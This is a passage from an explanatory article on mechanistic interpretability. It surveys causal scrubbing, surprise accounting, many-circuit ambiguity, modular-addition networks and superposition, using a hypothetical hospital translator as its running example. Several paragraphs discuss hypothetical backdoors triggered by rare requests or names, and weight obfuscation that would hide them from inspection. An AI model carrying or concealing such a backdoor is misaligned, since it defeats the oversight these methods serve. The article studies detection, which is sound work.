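For the ward's translator, one step might be deciding which quantifier comes first. The base sentence would be "every nurse gets a weekend off", and the source sentence would be "there is a weekend that every nurse has off". If researchers have found the activations that encode the decision, copying them from the source run into the base run should make the translator write ∃w ∀n Off(n, w) for the base sentence. A record of all the multiplications in one run would not let anyone predict this result.

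The method can only confirm or reject an algorithm that somebody has already thought of. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong candidates may miss structure that is there.

A related test, from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), makes all the permitted replacements at once. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and the remaining part, C, should make no difference. This implies two sorts of replacement:

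- If two inputs give the same result at some step, the network should do equally well with either one's activations at that step. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other.
- Activations that should not matter can come from any input at all. C's activation, for instance, can come from an input chosen at random.

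The procedure works backwards from the output to the input and makes such replacements at every step. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. Researchers report the share of performance that remains, where 0% is what the network would score if the correct answers were shuffled.

Redwood's team tried this on a small transformer (the standard design for language models) that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. Their explanation had three parts. The first identified the components that send the important information to the output, and the other two described what those components respond to. The first part and one of these descriptions preserved 88% or 84% of the performance, depending on which description they added. All three parts together preserved 72%, so the explanation became less accurate as it became more specific. The team also studied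 how a two-layer language model continues repeated sequences, such as predicting "Ortiz" after "Ana" because "Ana Ortiz" appeared earlier. Their first explanation preserved 35% of the performance, and a more complicated one preserved 86%.

A high score can still mislead. If two properties always occur together in the test data, causal scrubbing cannot show which of them the network detects. For example, if "weekend" means Saturday and Sunday in every test request, the explanation that the translator looks up the ward's definition would score as well as the explanation that it always assumes Saturday and Sunday. An explanation can also pass the test while leaving out a part of the network that suppresses a rule where it doesn't apply. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that its main contribution was negative, in that it showed existing explanations were poor and helped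 persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Another researcher replied that explanations of some toy networks had held up well under the same test.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a philosophical definition of what such tests are looking for. An explanation counts as mechanistic only if it meets four criteria, and for the ward's translator each one would exclude something:

| Criterion | What it requires | An account of the translator that fails it |
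|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It explains the network, not the software around it | "It gets the formula right because it can retry after an error message" |
| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist in the network | A rule of thumb that predicts well but matches nothing inside |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives an unbroken chain of causes from input to output | "It writes ∀ first because its purpose is to translate accurately" |
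| Falsifiable | Some experiment could show that it is wrong | An account that fits any result |

The first criterion is also a limitation, because people deal with whole systems. If the translator tries again whenever Lean rejects a formula, an explanation of the network alone covers only part of what the manager relies on.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then separate two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. Their stronger sense, which is the one that matters here, also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match what the network computes at each layer. How close the match must be depends on the purpose, since guaranteeing safety takes more precision than making a rough adjustment. They also admit that the enterprise depends on the unproven conjecture that people can understand most of the concepts networks use.

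### A calculation that predicts performance

The Alignment Research Center, the source of the diamond-in-the-vault example, uses a definition that does not require a human reader. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) defines an explanation of any model trained to reduce a loss as a mechanistic estimate of that loss. An estimate is mechanistic if someone derives it from the network's structure instead of averaging the results of running the network on a sample of inputs. For a model that has to pick one of ten numbers, "it will be right 10% of the time" is already a mechanistic estimate, though a crude one.

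The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why the organisation does not insist on proof. A proof about a network must allow for every way its parts might interact, including by accident. The worst cases add up, so a proof about a large network guarantees very little. The organisation therefore works with "heuristic explanations", which assume there is no further pattern until someone points one out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate. Unlike a proof, this estimate can be revised if someone finds a pattern in the digits.

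One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to check whether it gets as close to the true loss as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. Another is "surprise accounting", which measures how surprising the network's behaviour remains to someone who has the explanation. Surprise is calculated from probability in the same way as the training loss, and is expressed in bits.

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

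The first term covers everything in the explanation that just happened to work out. Without it, people could explain anything by listing enough coincidences.

The organisation's worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. An AND gate outputs "true" if both its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's top and bottom halves each have seven AND or OR gates and take the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate joins the two halves. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs "true" for all 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of inputs.

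With no explanation, each of the 256 results had an even chance of being "false", so the total surprise is 256 bits. There are three patterns to notice, one after another:

- **The final gate is an OR.** It could have been an AND, so this costs 1 bit. An OR gate gives "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so each result now carries log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits, or 106.25 bits for all 256.
- **The NOT gates in the two halves correspond.** At the eight inputs, a NOT appears in one half exactly where it is missing in the other, and everywhere else the halves agree. There are 15 such pairs, which cost 15 bits. The two halves now tend slightly to disagree, which raises the chance of "true" at the final gate from 75% to 78.125%.
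- **The other gates are opposites.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the reverse. These seven pairs cost 7 bits. The bottom half is now exactly the negation of the top half, and "something or its opposite" is always true, so no surprise remains.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
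| The final OR gate | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The pattern of NOT gates costs almost as much as it saves, and becomes valuable only in combination with the last pattern.

Under Hilton's definition, a model is fully understood when the explanation's total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. In this circuit, the top half was random, the bottom half had to match it in 15 + 7 places, and the final gate had to be an OR. A random circuit would meet all 23 conditions about once in 2²³ ≈ 8.4 million attempts, so selecting this one took 23 bits of optimisation. The explanation's total surprise is also 23 bits, so it meets the definition and there is no reason to look for a better one. For a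 trained network, the number of bits of optimisation reflects how far training narrowed down the possible parameters.

This standard has the advantage of defining when an explanation is finished. One weakness is that the number of bits an explanation needs depends partly on what we choose to assume. The final gate takes 1 bit to specify only if we assume that AND and OR were the only candidates and equally likely, and it is far from obvious what to assume for a network with billions of parameters. A full explanation also need not make sense to anyone. If a network has memorised a list of facts and no shorter explanation exists, the list itself meets the standard. The ward manager could have a translator that meets the standard and still not know how it interprets "weekend".

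The standard also concerns an average, so even a very accurate estimate can miss a backdoor that affects one request in a million, because it barely changes the loss. The Alignment Research Center hopes to address this by building the explanation alongside the model during training, so that it accounts for anything training puts in the model. As of January 2026, the organisation thought it had fully understood only networks with at most a few dozen parameters.

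### When many explanations pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether only one explanation of a given behaviour can pass a strict test, using networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

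There is more than one way to test whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 using simple logic gates. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and outputs 1 if either holds. To explain a network that does this, we have to identify which algorithm it uses and which neurons carry out each step.

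Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations of how a network with six hidden neurons computes exclusive or. They first ran every circuit in the network alone, with the rest deleted, and found 85 that computed exclusive or perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that fitted the activations in each of these circuits, and found an average of 535.8 complete readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and using transplants to test where in the network each might be. Both candidates scored a perfect 1, in a total of 159 placements. The network therefore had more than 45,000 explanations that passed, most of them incompatible with one another.

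As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from neurons, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn up to four tasks at once, probably because it had fewer spare neurons. Language models use the same parameters for many tasks, so toy networks may exaggerate the problem.

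Much of the trouble arises because deleting everything outside a circuit shows that the circuit could do the job alone, but not that the full network relies on it. A translator might have two separate pathways, each able to put the quantifiers in the right order without the other. Two researchers who each kept a different pathway would both find that theirs worked and declare it the explanation. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help if they are the same size, but switching the pathways off one at a time and then together would reveal both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions to address it.

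The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Several interpretability methods, including circuit discovery and causal abstraction, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. At a minimum, therefore, an explanation should fit the trained network much better than anything the same method finds in a randomised copy.

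Some of the variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a single network should have several explanations at different levels of detail, just as a recipe and a chemical analysis can both correctly describe a cake. Méloux and colleagues excluded this case by comparing only explanations of the same type. But they note that even in physics, two formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities and predict the same motions.

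It is unclear whether the variety in real language models is of the harmless kind. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models, a family of openly published language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Varying the inputs led to different circuits for the same task, but the circuits were interchangeable in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three families of models on ordinary questions and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If the same is true of translators, explanations will be least certain for ambiguous requests, where the manager needs them most.

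Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each network has a single true explanation of its behaviour. They argue that it would be a miracle for a wrong explanation to correctly predict the activations layer after layer. The exclusive-or network shows that wrong explanations can pass an easy test, since tens of thousands of incompatible ones did. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard is stricter than the circuit test, because it requires correct predictions for every layer of the full network, while the circuit test only checks what a fragment can do alone.

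The result of Méloux and colleagues means that passing one of the usual tests is weak evidence for an explanation, though researchers can still search for explanations. For a translator, it matters whether the surviving explanations make different predictions. If two accounts agree on every ordinary request but disagree about a ward whose weekend begins on Friday night, researchers can look for a request or transplant on which their predictions differ and test it. If no possible experiment could distinguish the accounts, the manager has no reason to care which one is true.

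### One behaviour or the whole model

An explanation covers some set of inputs. Redwood's covered strings of brackets, and the shapes network had only 81 possible inputs. When researchers say they have explained how a language model does something, they usually mean one behaviour on one collection of examples. Understanding everything the model does on every input would be a far larger achievement. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that, even for one behaviour, swapping in equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit, and that an explanation can look faithful on the examples used to find it but fail on others.

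The ward manager needs an explanation of translation alone, not the larger achievement. Her translator can probably also write limericks, but she can rely on its translations without knowing how it does that. The explanation does have to hold for every request the ward might send, however oddly worded. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, so nobody can try them all as Geiger and colleagues could with the shapes. The hospital could shrink the set by making managers choose from fixed phrases, but then it would have little need for a language model. The explanation must also cover the solver's answers. A solver trying to influence people could pick unusual answers, so an explanation that holds only for typical ones is not enough.

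She also needs some assurance about the rest of the network. Even if she understood perfectly how the translator normally orders its quantifiers, a backdoor elsewhere could reverse the order whenever a request contains a certain name. Ruling this out requires showing that the other parts do not interfere with translation. That is a claim about the whole model, but a much more modest one than a full explanation.

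Claims of this sort are hard to establish. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, one neuron in an image-recognition network detects curves and passes its signal to a second curve detector. The connection explains the second neuron's behaviour only if no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume that none does unless they find one, which is reasonable when the only worry is an accident of training. It is much less reasonable when someone may have planted a backdoor, because that person would have tried to hide it.

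## How completely have the smallest neural networks been explained?

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining networks that do one exact task, such as adding two numbers. Every input has a known right answer, and a computer can often try every input, so explanations are fairly easy to check. If complete explanations are hard to find even for these networks, there is little reason to expect one soon for a translator with billions of parameters.

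### Adding numbers on a clock

Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add on a 113-hour clock. The model has about 226,000 parameters and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those sums and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it rather suddenly began to get almost all the others right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

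The network had learned to place numbers on a circle and add them by rotation. On an ordinary clock face, where each hour is a turn of 30°, the method works like this:

1. Turn 8 into an angle of 240° and 6 into an angle of 180°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 420°, which is a full circle plus 60°.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and 60°. The answer 2 is at 60° exactly, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

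The network stores the sines and cosines of the angles, not the angles themselves, and combines these values using trigonometric identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. In the example, this gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°.

One circle isn't enough, because the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 both score 0.87. With 113 hours, the neighbours would score 0.998. The network therefore repeats the sum on other circles, where each hour is a larger turn, and adds up the scores. A second circle with 150° per hour already helps a great deal:

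| Answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The trained network used five circles, each with its own frequency, which is the number of full turns in 113 hours.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's parts. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency reproduced more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. When they replaced all 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. They also ran ablations, which switch off part of a network to see what changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance. When they removed everything except those five, the loss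 fell by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to measure how much the network relied on rotation at each stage of training. The rotation method had been forming since about the 1,400th pass, thousands of passes before the network's answers to new sums improved. Anyone who had watched only the test scores during that time would have concluded that the network was learning nothing except the training sums.

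### What the first explanation left out

Nanda and colleagues described the network as fully reverse engineered. They had shown that the middle block of neurons produces the required products of sines and cosines, but not how. These neurons are ReLUs, which replace any negative total with zero, so no single neuron can multiply. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) identified this gap in the explanation and found that the neurons together approximate an integral, in the way that the areas of many thin strips add up to the area under a curve.

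*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that transformers much like the original often learn a "pizza" algorithm instead of the "clock" described above, and sometimes several imperfect copies of it at once. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives formulas showing that a clock network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points on the circle, whereas a pizza network only adds them. Adding them gives the direction of the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives their sum, 14, or 2 o'clock. If the two numbers are opposite each other, like 2 and 8, the midpoint is the centre of the clock and has no direction, so the network needs other circles for those cases.

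A network's output can closely fit the formulas for one algorithm even when the network uses the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) constructed artificial examples of both and found that the clock formulas account for 81% of the variation in a pizza network's output, and the pizza formulas for 81% of the variation in a clock network's. A better test is whether adding the pizza formulas to the clock formulas improves the fit. This improved the fit by 19 percentage points for the artificial pizza network, but by at most about 0.1 points for the study's trained networks, so those were clock networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm. If so, the disagreement over which one networks use is partly about how abstractly to describe them.

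Researchers can also mistake a simple network for a complicated one. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the apparent complexity came from the analysis. These networks represent each number as a power of some base and add the exponents. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Reordering the numbers by exponent shows that the network uses only a few frequencies, as it does for addition. A translator that looks tangled might likewise be simpler than it seems, but researchers would have to find the right way to analyze it.

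### Turning an explanation into a proof

All of these corrections came from people re-examining networks that others had already explained. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that depends less on a researcher's judgment. Under this test, people who understand a network should be able to prove how accurate it is with less computation than running it on every input.

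Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A network pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. Given 10, 12, 11 and 5, it would put about 73% of its attention on the 12, 21% on the 11, 6% on the 10 and almost none on the 5, so it would output 12.

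There are 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its accuracy exactly without requiring any understanding of how it works, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The explanation makes a shorter proof possible. Because of how attention averages what it copies, a network that is right on certain simple inputs must also be right on inputs that mix them. The simple inputs contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). A computer can check these, assuming the least favourable order for each, and count how many of the 16.8 million inputs they cover.

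Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by using the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The proof can group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case among them, instead of checking each one separately.

| Proof | What it uses from the explanation | Operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try everything | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
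| Check simple inputs | How attention combines numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check groups of simple inputs | Also that attention follows size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proven accuracy is a lower bound on the network's actual accuracy. The bound falls because a proof must assume that anything the explanation leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible. The second proof leaves about 790,000 inputs without a guarantee, although a typical network gets only about 13,000 wrong. More faithful explanations should therefore give tighter bounds, and they did. Among the 151 networks, proofs of the same length tended to establish a higher accuracy when attention followed size more closely.

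Small unexplained remainders are the main obstacle. A simple approximation to each of the matrices behind the attention scores is nearly right, but adding up the worst-case errors gives a bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why these errors don't build up. They studied networks with only one layer, whereas a translator has several dozen.

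Compact proofs also helped resolve a disagreement about a related task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing any two in succession has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Researchers trained small networks to name that single rearrangement when given the two. Modular addition has the same kind of mathematical structure, called a group, but with rotations instead of rearrangements. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explained the networks as multiplying matrices that represent the rearrangements. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used exactly the same set-up but concluded that neurons sort rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

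Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, could not get a useful lower bound on accuracy from either earlier explanation. The matrix explanation did not cover how the ReLUs multiply, and the explanation based on classes also fit weights that would work badly. Wu and colleagues noticed that the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors in the same way that the rearrangements shuffle objects, which explains both earlier findings. They used this to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input.

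For about half of the networks, however, the proof established nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many departed from the explanation, for instance by leaving out some of the pairs of vectors it requires. Yet all 100 networks fitted both of the older descriptions. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that had supported the account based on classes, using a network where that account could not be true, and the results again supported it.

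### Finding the second-largest number

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released Hilton's AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to the field. Hilton asks for a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy, which need not be a proof, and counts a network as fully understood only if the explanation passes surprise accounting.

The networks that his team has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Given 4, 9 and 7, the right answer is "third". The network reads one number at a time and keeps a running record in a few neurons, which start at zero. With d neurons and a list of n numbers, it has three matrices:

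- **Input to neurons:** d parameters, one for the effect of the new number on each neuron.
- **Neurons to neurons:** d² parameters, for the effect of each neuron's old value on every neuron's new value.
- **Neurons to output:** n × d parameters, which turn the final values into one score per position.

| Neurons (d) | List length (n) | d + d² + nd | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 | 10 | over 99.99% |
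| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 | 432 | 95.3% |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. Hilton's version of the smallest network, which has hand-picked weights, is always right and shows how the trained one works. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the two neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number. The second number changes them to 5 − 3 = 2 and 3 − 5 = −2, and the ReLU replaces the −2 with zero. Only the first neuron is now active, which means the second number was larger, so the network answers "first". If the inputs arrive in the opposite order, only the second neuron is active and the network answers "second".

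The trained network has slightly different weights, and Hilton could work out how often they make it give the wrong answer. The possible pairs of inputs form a plane, which ReLUs divide into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are constants. This formula always gives the right answer in four of the wedges, but in the other two it would do so only if a₀ and a₁ were exactly equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong on 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or about 1 part in 13,000. The measured error rate is almost the same, but finding it by trial would take tens of thousands of runs.

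The network with 32 parameters has so many regions that checking each one would not count as a good explanation. Hilton's team noticed that parts of the network nearly mirror one another, so they could use one calculation in place of several. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as random sampling. Hilton believes the team "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure of that than of their understanding of the smallest one. They understood it well enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

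In the network with 432 parameters, the team had to look for neurons with recognisable functions, and found five. One stores the largest number seen before the latest, and another stores the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. The other three compare the latest number with the maximum of the list, leaving out either one particular earlier number or none. These maxima are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. Hilton's team used this idea to design a network with 22 neurons that is right 99% of the time.

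However, the trained network has only 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 connect strongly to many others. The team could not match most of the trained neurons to those in their own design. They also had no way to account for the errors in their approximate descriptions, which grew as they moved on to more complicated neurons. They could explain part of the network and had a good idea of how a network could do the task, but they could not calculate from the weights that this one would be right 95.3% of the time.

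### Why random sampling is hard to beat

Running the network on random lists gives an estimate of that figure. Ten thousand runs take about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second, and the estimate is typically within 0.2 percentage points of the true value. A mechanistic estimate has to match that accuracy with the same amount of computation. Accuracy is averaged across many slightly altered copies of the network so that a lucky guess doesn't count.

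Hilton would consider this a major research breakthrough for the 432-parameter network, even though the accuracy itself is of no interest. Sampling works equally well on any network, however complicated. A calculation from the weights could match it only by capturing nearly everything that affects the accuracy, using little compute. Such a calculation might also work where sampling fails. Suppose a backdoor in the ward's translator affects one request in a million. Ten thousand random test requests have about a 1% chance of including one that triggers it, while a calculation from the weights might reveal the backdoor without any such request.

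Readers of Hilton's post soon attempted the challenge. One found that the activations of four neurons depend almost entirely on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another reported that almost every ablation badly hurts the network's performance, so it seems to need all 16 neurons. This reader also reported that the network encodes the position of its answer as something like an angle. Hilton asked whether the second reader could turn this into an estimate of accuracy by deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. The reader replied with code that predicts the network's final state given which neurons are active at each step, but the code does not estimate the network's accuracy.

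The Alignment Research Center has made more progress on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that starts from the distribution of possible inputs and approximates how each layer transforms it, without running the network. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that this method beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also estimate the probability of events too rare for a comparable number of samples to reveal.

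Those networks have about 330,000 weights, but they are easier than AlgZoo's in one respect, because they are random. The details of a random network largely average out. Training creates specific patterns that don't, so the calculation needs information about which patterns matter. Narrow networks and very deep ones are also open problems. The 432-parameter network is trained and only 16 neurons wide, and it applies the same layer ten times in a row.

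Finding the patterns may be the hardest part. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the organisation does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. It adds that cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, inspecting them afterwards would be hopeless. The organisation therefore wants to record patterns as training creates them, so a hospital would need the translator's training history as well as its weights.

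### Does the difficulty grow with size?

The simplest reading of AlgZoo is that a full explanation of a language model is far out of reach. The method Hilton's team used worked on a network with 32 parameters but failed on one with 432, and the number of regions to check grows exponentially with depth. A translator with 4 billion parameters is about nine million times as large as the network on which the method failed. Hilton adds that language models can do AlgZoo's tasks, so a full explanation of one would have to include how it does them.

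But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Nanda's network is more than 500 times as large as the 432-parameter one, yet its method can be described in a few lines. The regularity of the method and the room the network has to keep its parts separate seem to matter more. Hilton's hand-built design is easy to follow partly because it uses 22 neurons for a job that the trained network does with 16. A language model has much more room, but it also has vastly more to fit in. There is some evidence that regular methods still appear at that scale. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, also adds by using several circles and reuses them to work out which month is six months after August.

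Exact tasks could also set a stricter standard than a translator needs to meet. Hilton asks for an account of everything that affects a network's accuracy, even by a fraction of a percentage point. The ward manager only has to rely on the translations, so a much less complete account could be enough for her. Understanding five neurons out of sixteen falls short of Hilton's standard, but if those five had controlled the order of the quantifiers, the ward manager would have learned most of what she wanted to know.

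Exact tasks are easier in other ways. Researchers who study modular addition know what the network is supposed to compute, can list every input, and can draw on centuries of mathematics for ideas about how the network might compute it. No comparable theory covers a manager's English. Choosing between ∀n ∃w and ∃w ∀n is close to an exact task, but recognising which one the manager meant is not.

People may not have to produce or even read the explanations. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is betting that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it. If so, an automatic search could find explanations at any scale. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the odds of this at less than even. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, such an explanation could be as large as the network itself. A program could use it to estimate how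 often the translator will swap two quantifiers, but the manager would have to trust that estimate.

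## How much of a small language model can be explained today?

Nobody has fully explained a language model of any size. A model trained on ordinary text has no exact task to check an explanation against, so researchers report only what share of its parts they can describe and how much of its performance remains when they remove the rest. In recent work, that share ranges from under 1% of a model's weights to about 90% of its neurons. Much of this range comes from differences in what researchers chose to describe and how strictly they tested their descriptions.

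### Why neurons and weights are hard to read

Neurons are the obvious parts to study first, but early attempts to interpret them had little success. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) describes two projects from 2023. In one, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the other, even by the most generous measure, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable. Many neurons respond to things with no obvious connection. For example, a neuron in one image-recognition network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

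The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose a model has room for only two numbers but has three concepts to represent. It can give each concept its own direction in the plane, 120° apart:

- **"nurse":** (1, 0)
- **"weekend":** (−0.5, 0.87)
- **"off":** (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect whether "nurse" is present, a later layer multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in the "nurse" direction and adds the results. If only "nurse" is present, this gives 1. If only "weekend" is present, it gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so the overlap causes no error. If both are present, the stored numbers are (0.5, 0.87), and each concept reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement works well as long as the concepts seldom occur together. But neither stored number represents anything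 by itself, so a researcher who studied them one at a time would be confused.

If this is what networks do, the meaningful units are directions, and researchers can find them with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It is trained to reproduce a layer's activations accurately as a sum of only a few "features" from a long list. A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation, using features to predict the output of a block of neurons from its input.

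Features are much easier to name than neurons, but they belong to the second network, which may not work the way the original does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists further problems, including duplicate features and features that change when training is repeated from a different random start. A longer list of features can also split a broad feature into many narrow ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) points out that a long enough list could give every training example its own feature, which would memorise the data without explaining anything.

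### All the connections in a one-layer model

Even a perfect list of features would not explain the connections between them, and these connections also overlap. In August 2026, an Anthropic team measured this overlap in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and computer code (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread).

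The simplest route through the model goes straight from the current token to the prediction of the next one. One matrix turns each of the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary into 256 numbers, and another turns those 256 numbers into a score for each possible next token. Together the two matrices hold about 2.1 million parameters. Multiplying them gives one number for each of the 4,096² ≈ 16.8 million pairs of tokens. Each number is how much seeing the first token raises or lowers the score of the second. The team calls these numbers virtual weights because the model behaves as if it had them but does not store them.

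The same multiplication works for the other routes once a transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the neurons. Each of the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions is a possible source, for a total of 5,120. The model also has four attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel.

| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token to prediction | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
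| Current token to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to prediction | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Attended tokens to prediction | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Attended tokens to features | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Which tokens attend to which | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |
| Total | | 331.4 million |

Training can adjust only 2.9 million numbers, so it cannot set 331 million connections independently. Some connections are side effects of others. The team calls a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant to the model's behaviour or makes that behaviour worse.

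The training text included academic titles in capitals, and the model can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever that connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model predicts "E" because all three of its routes score it fairly highly, though none ranks it first. The direct route gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention route to "ely" and the neuron route to "ATION".

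Reading off the largest connections would therefore give a false picture of what the model had learned. The team used two better measures. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss on average. The "utions" connection is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and both often follow "IN" in capitalised text.

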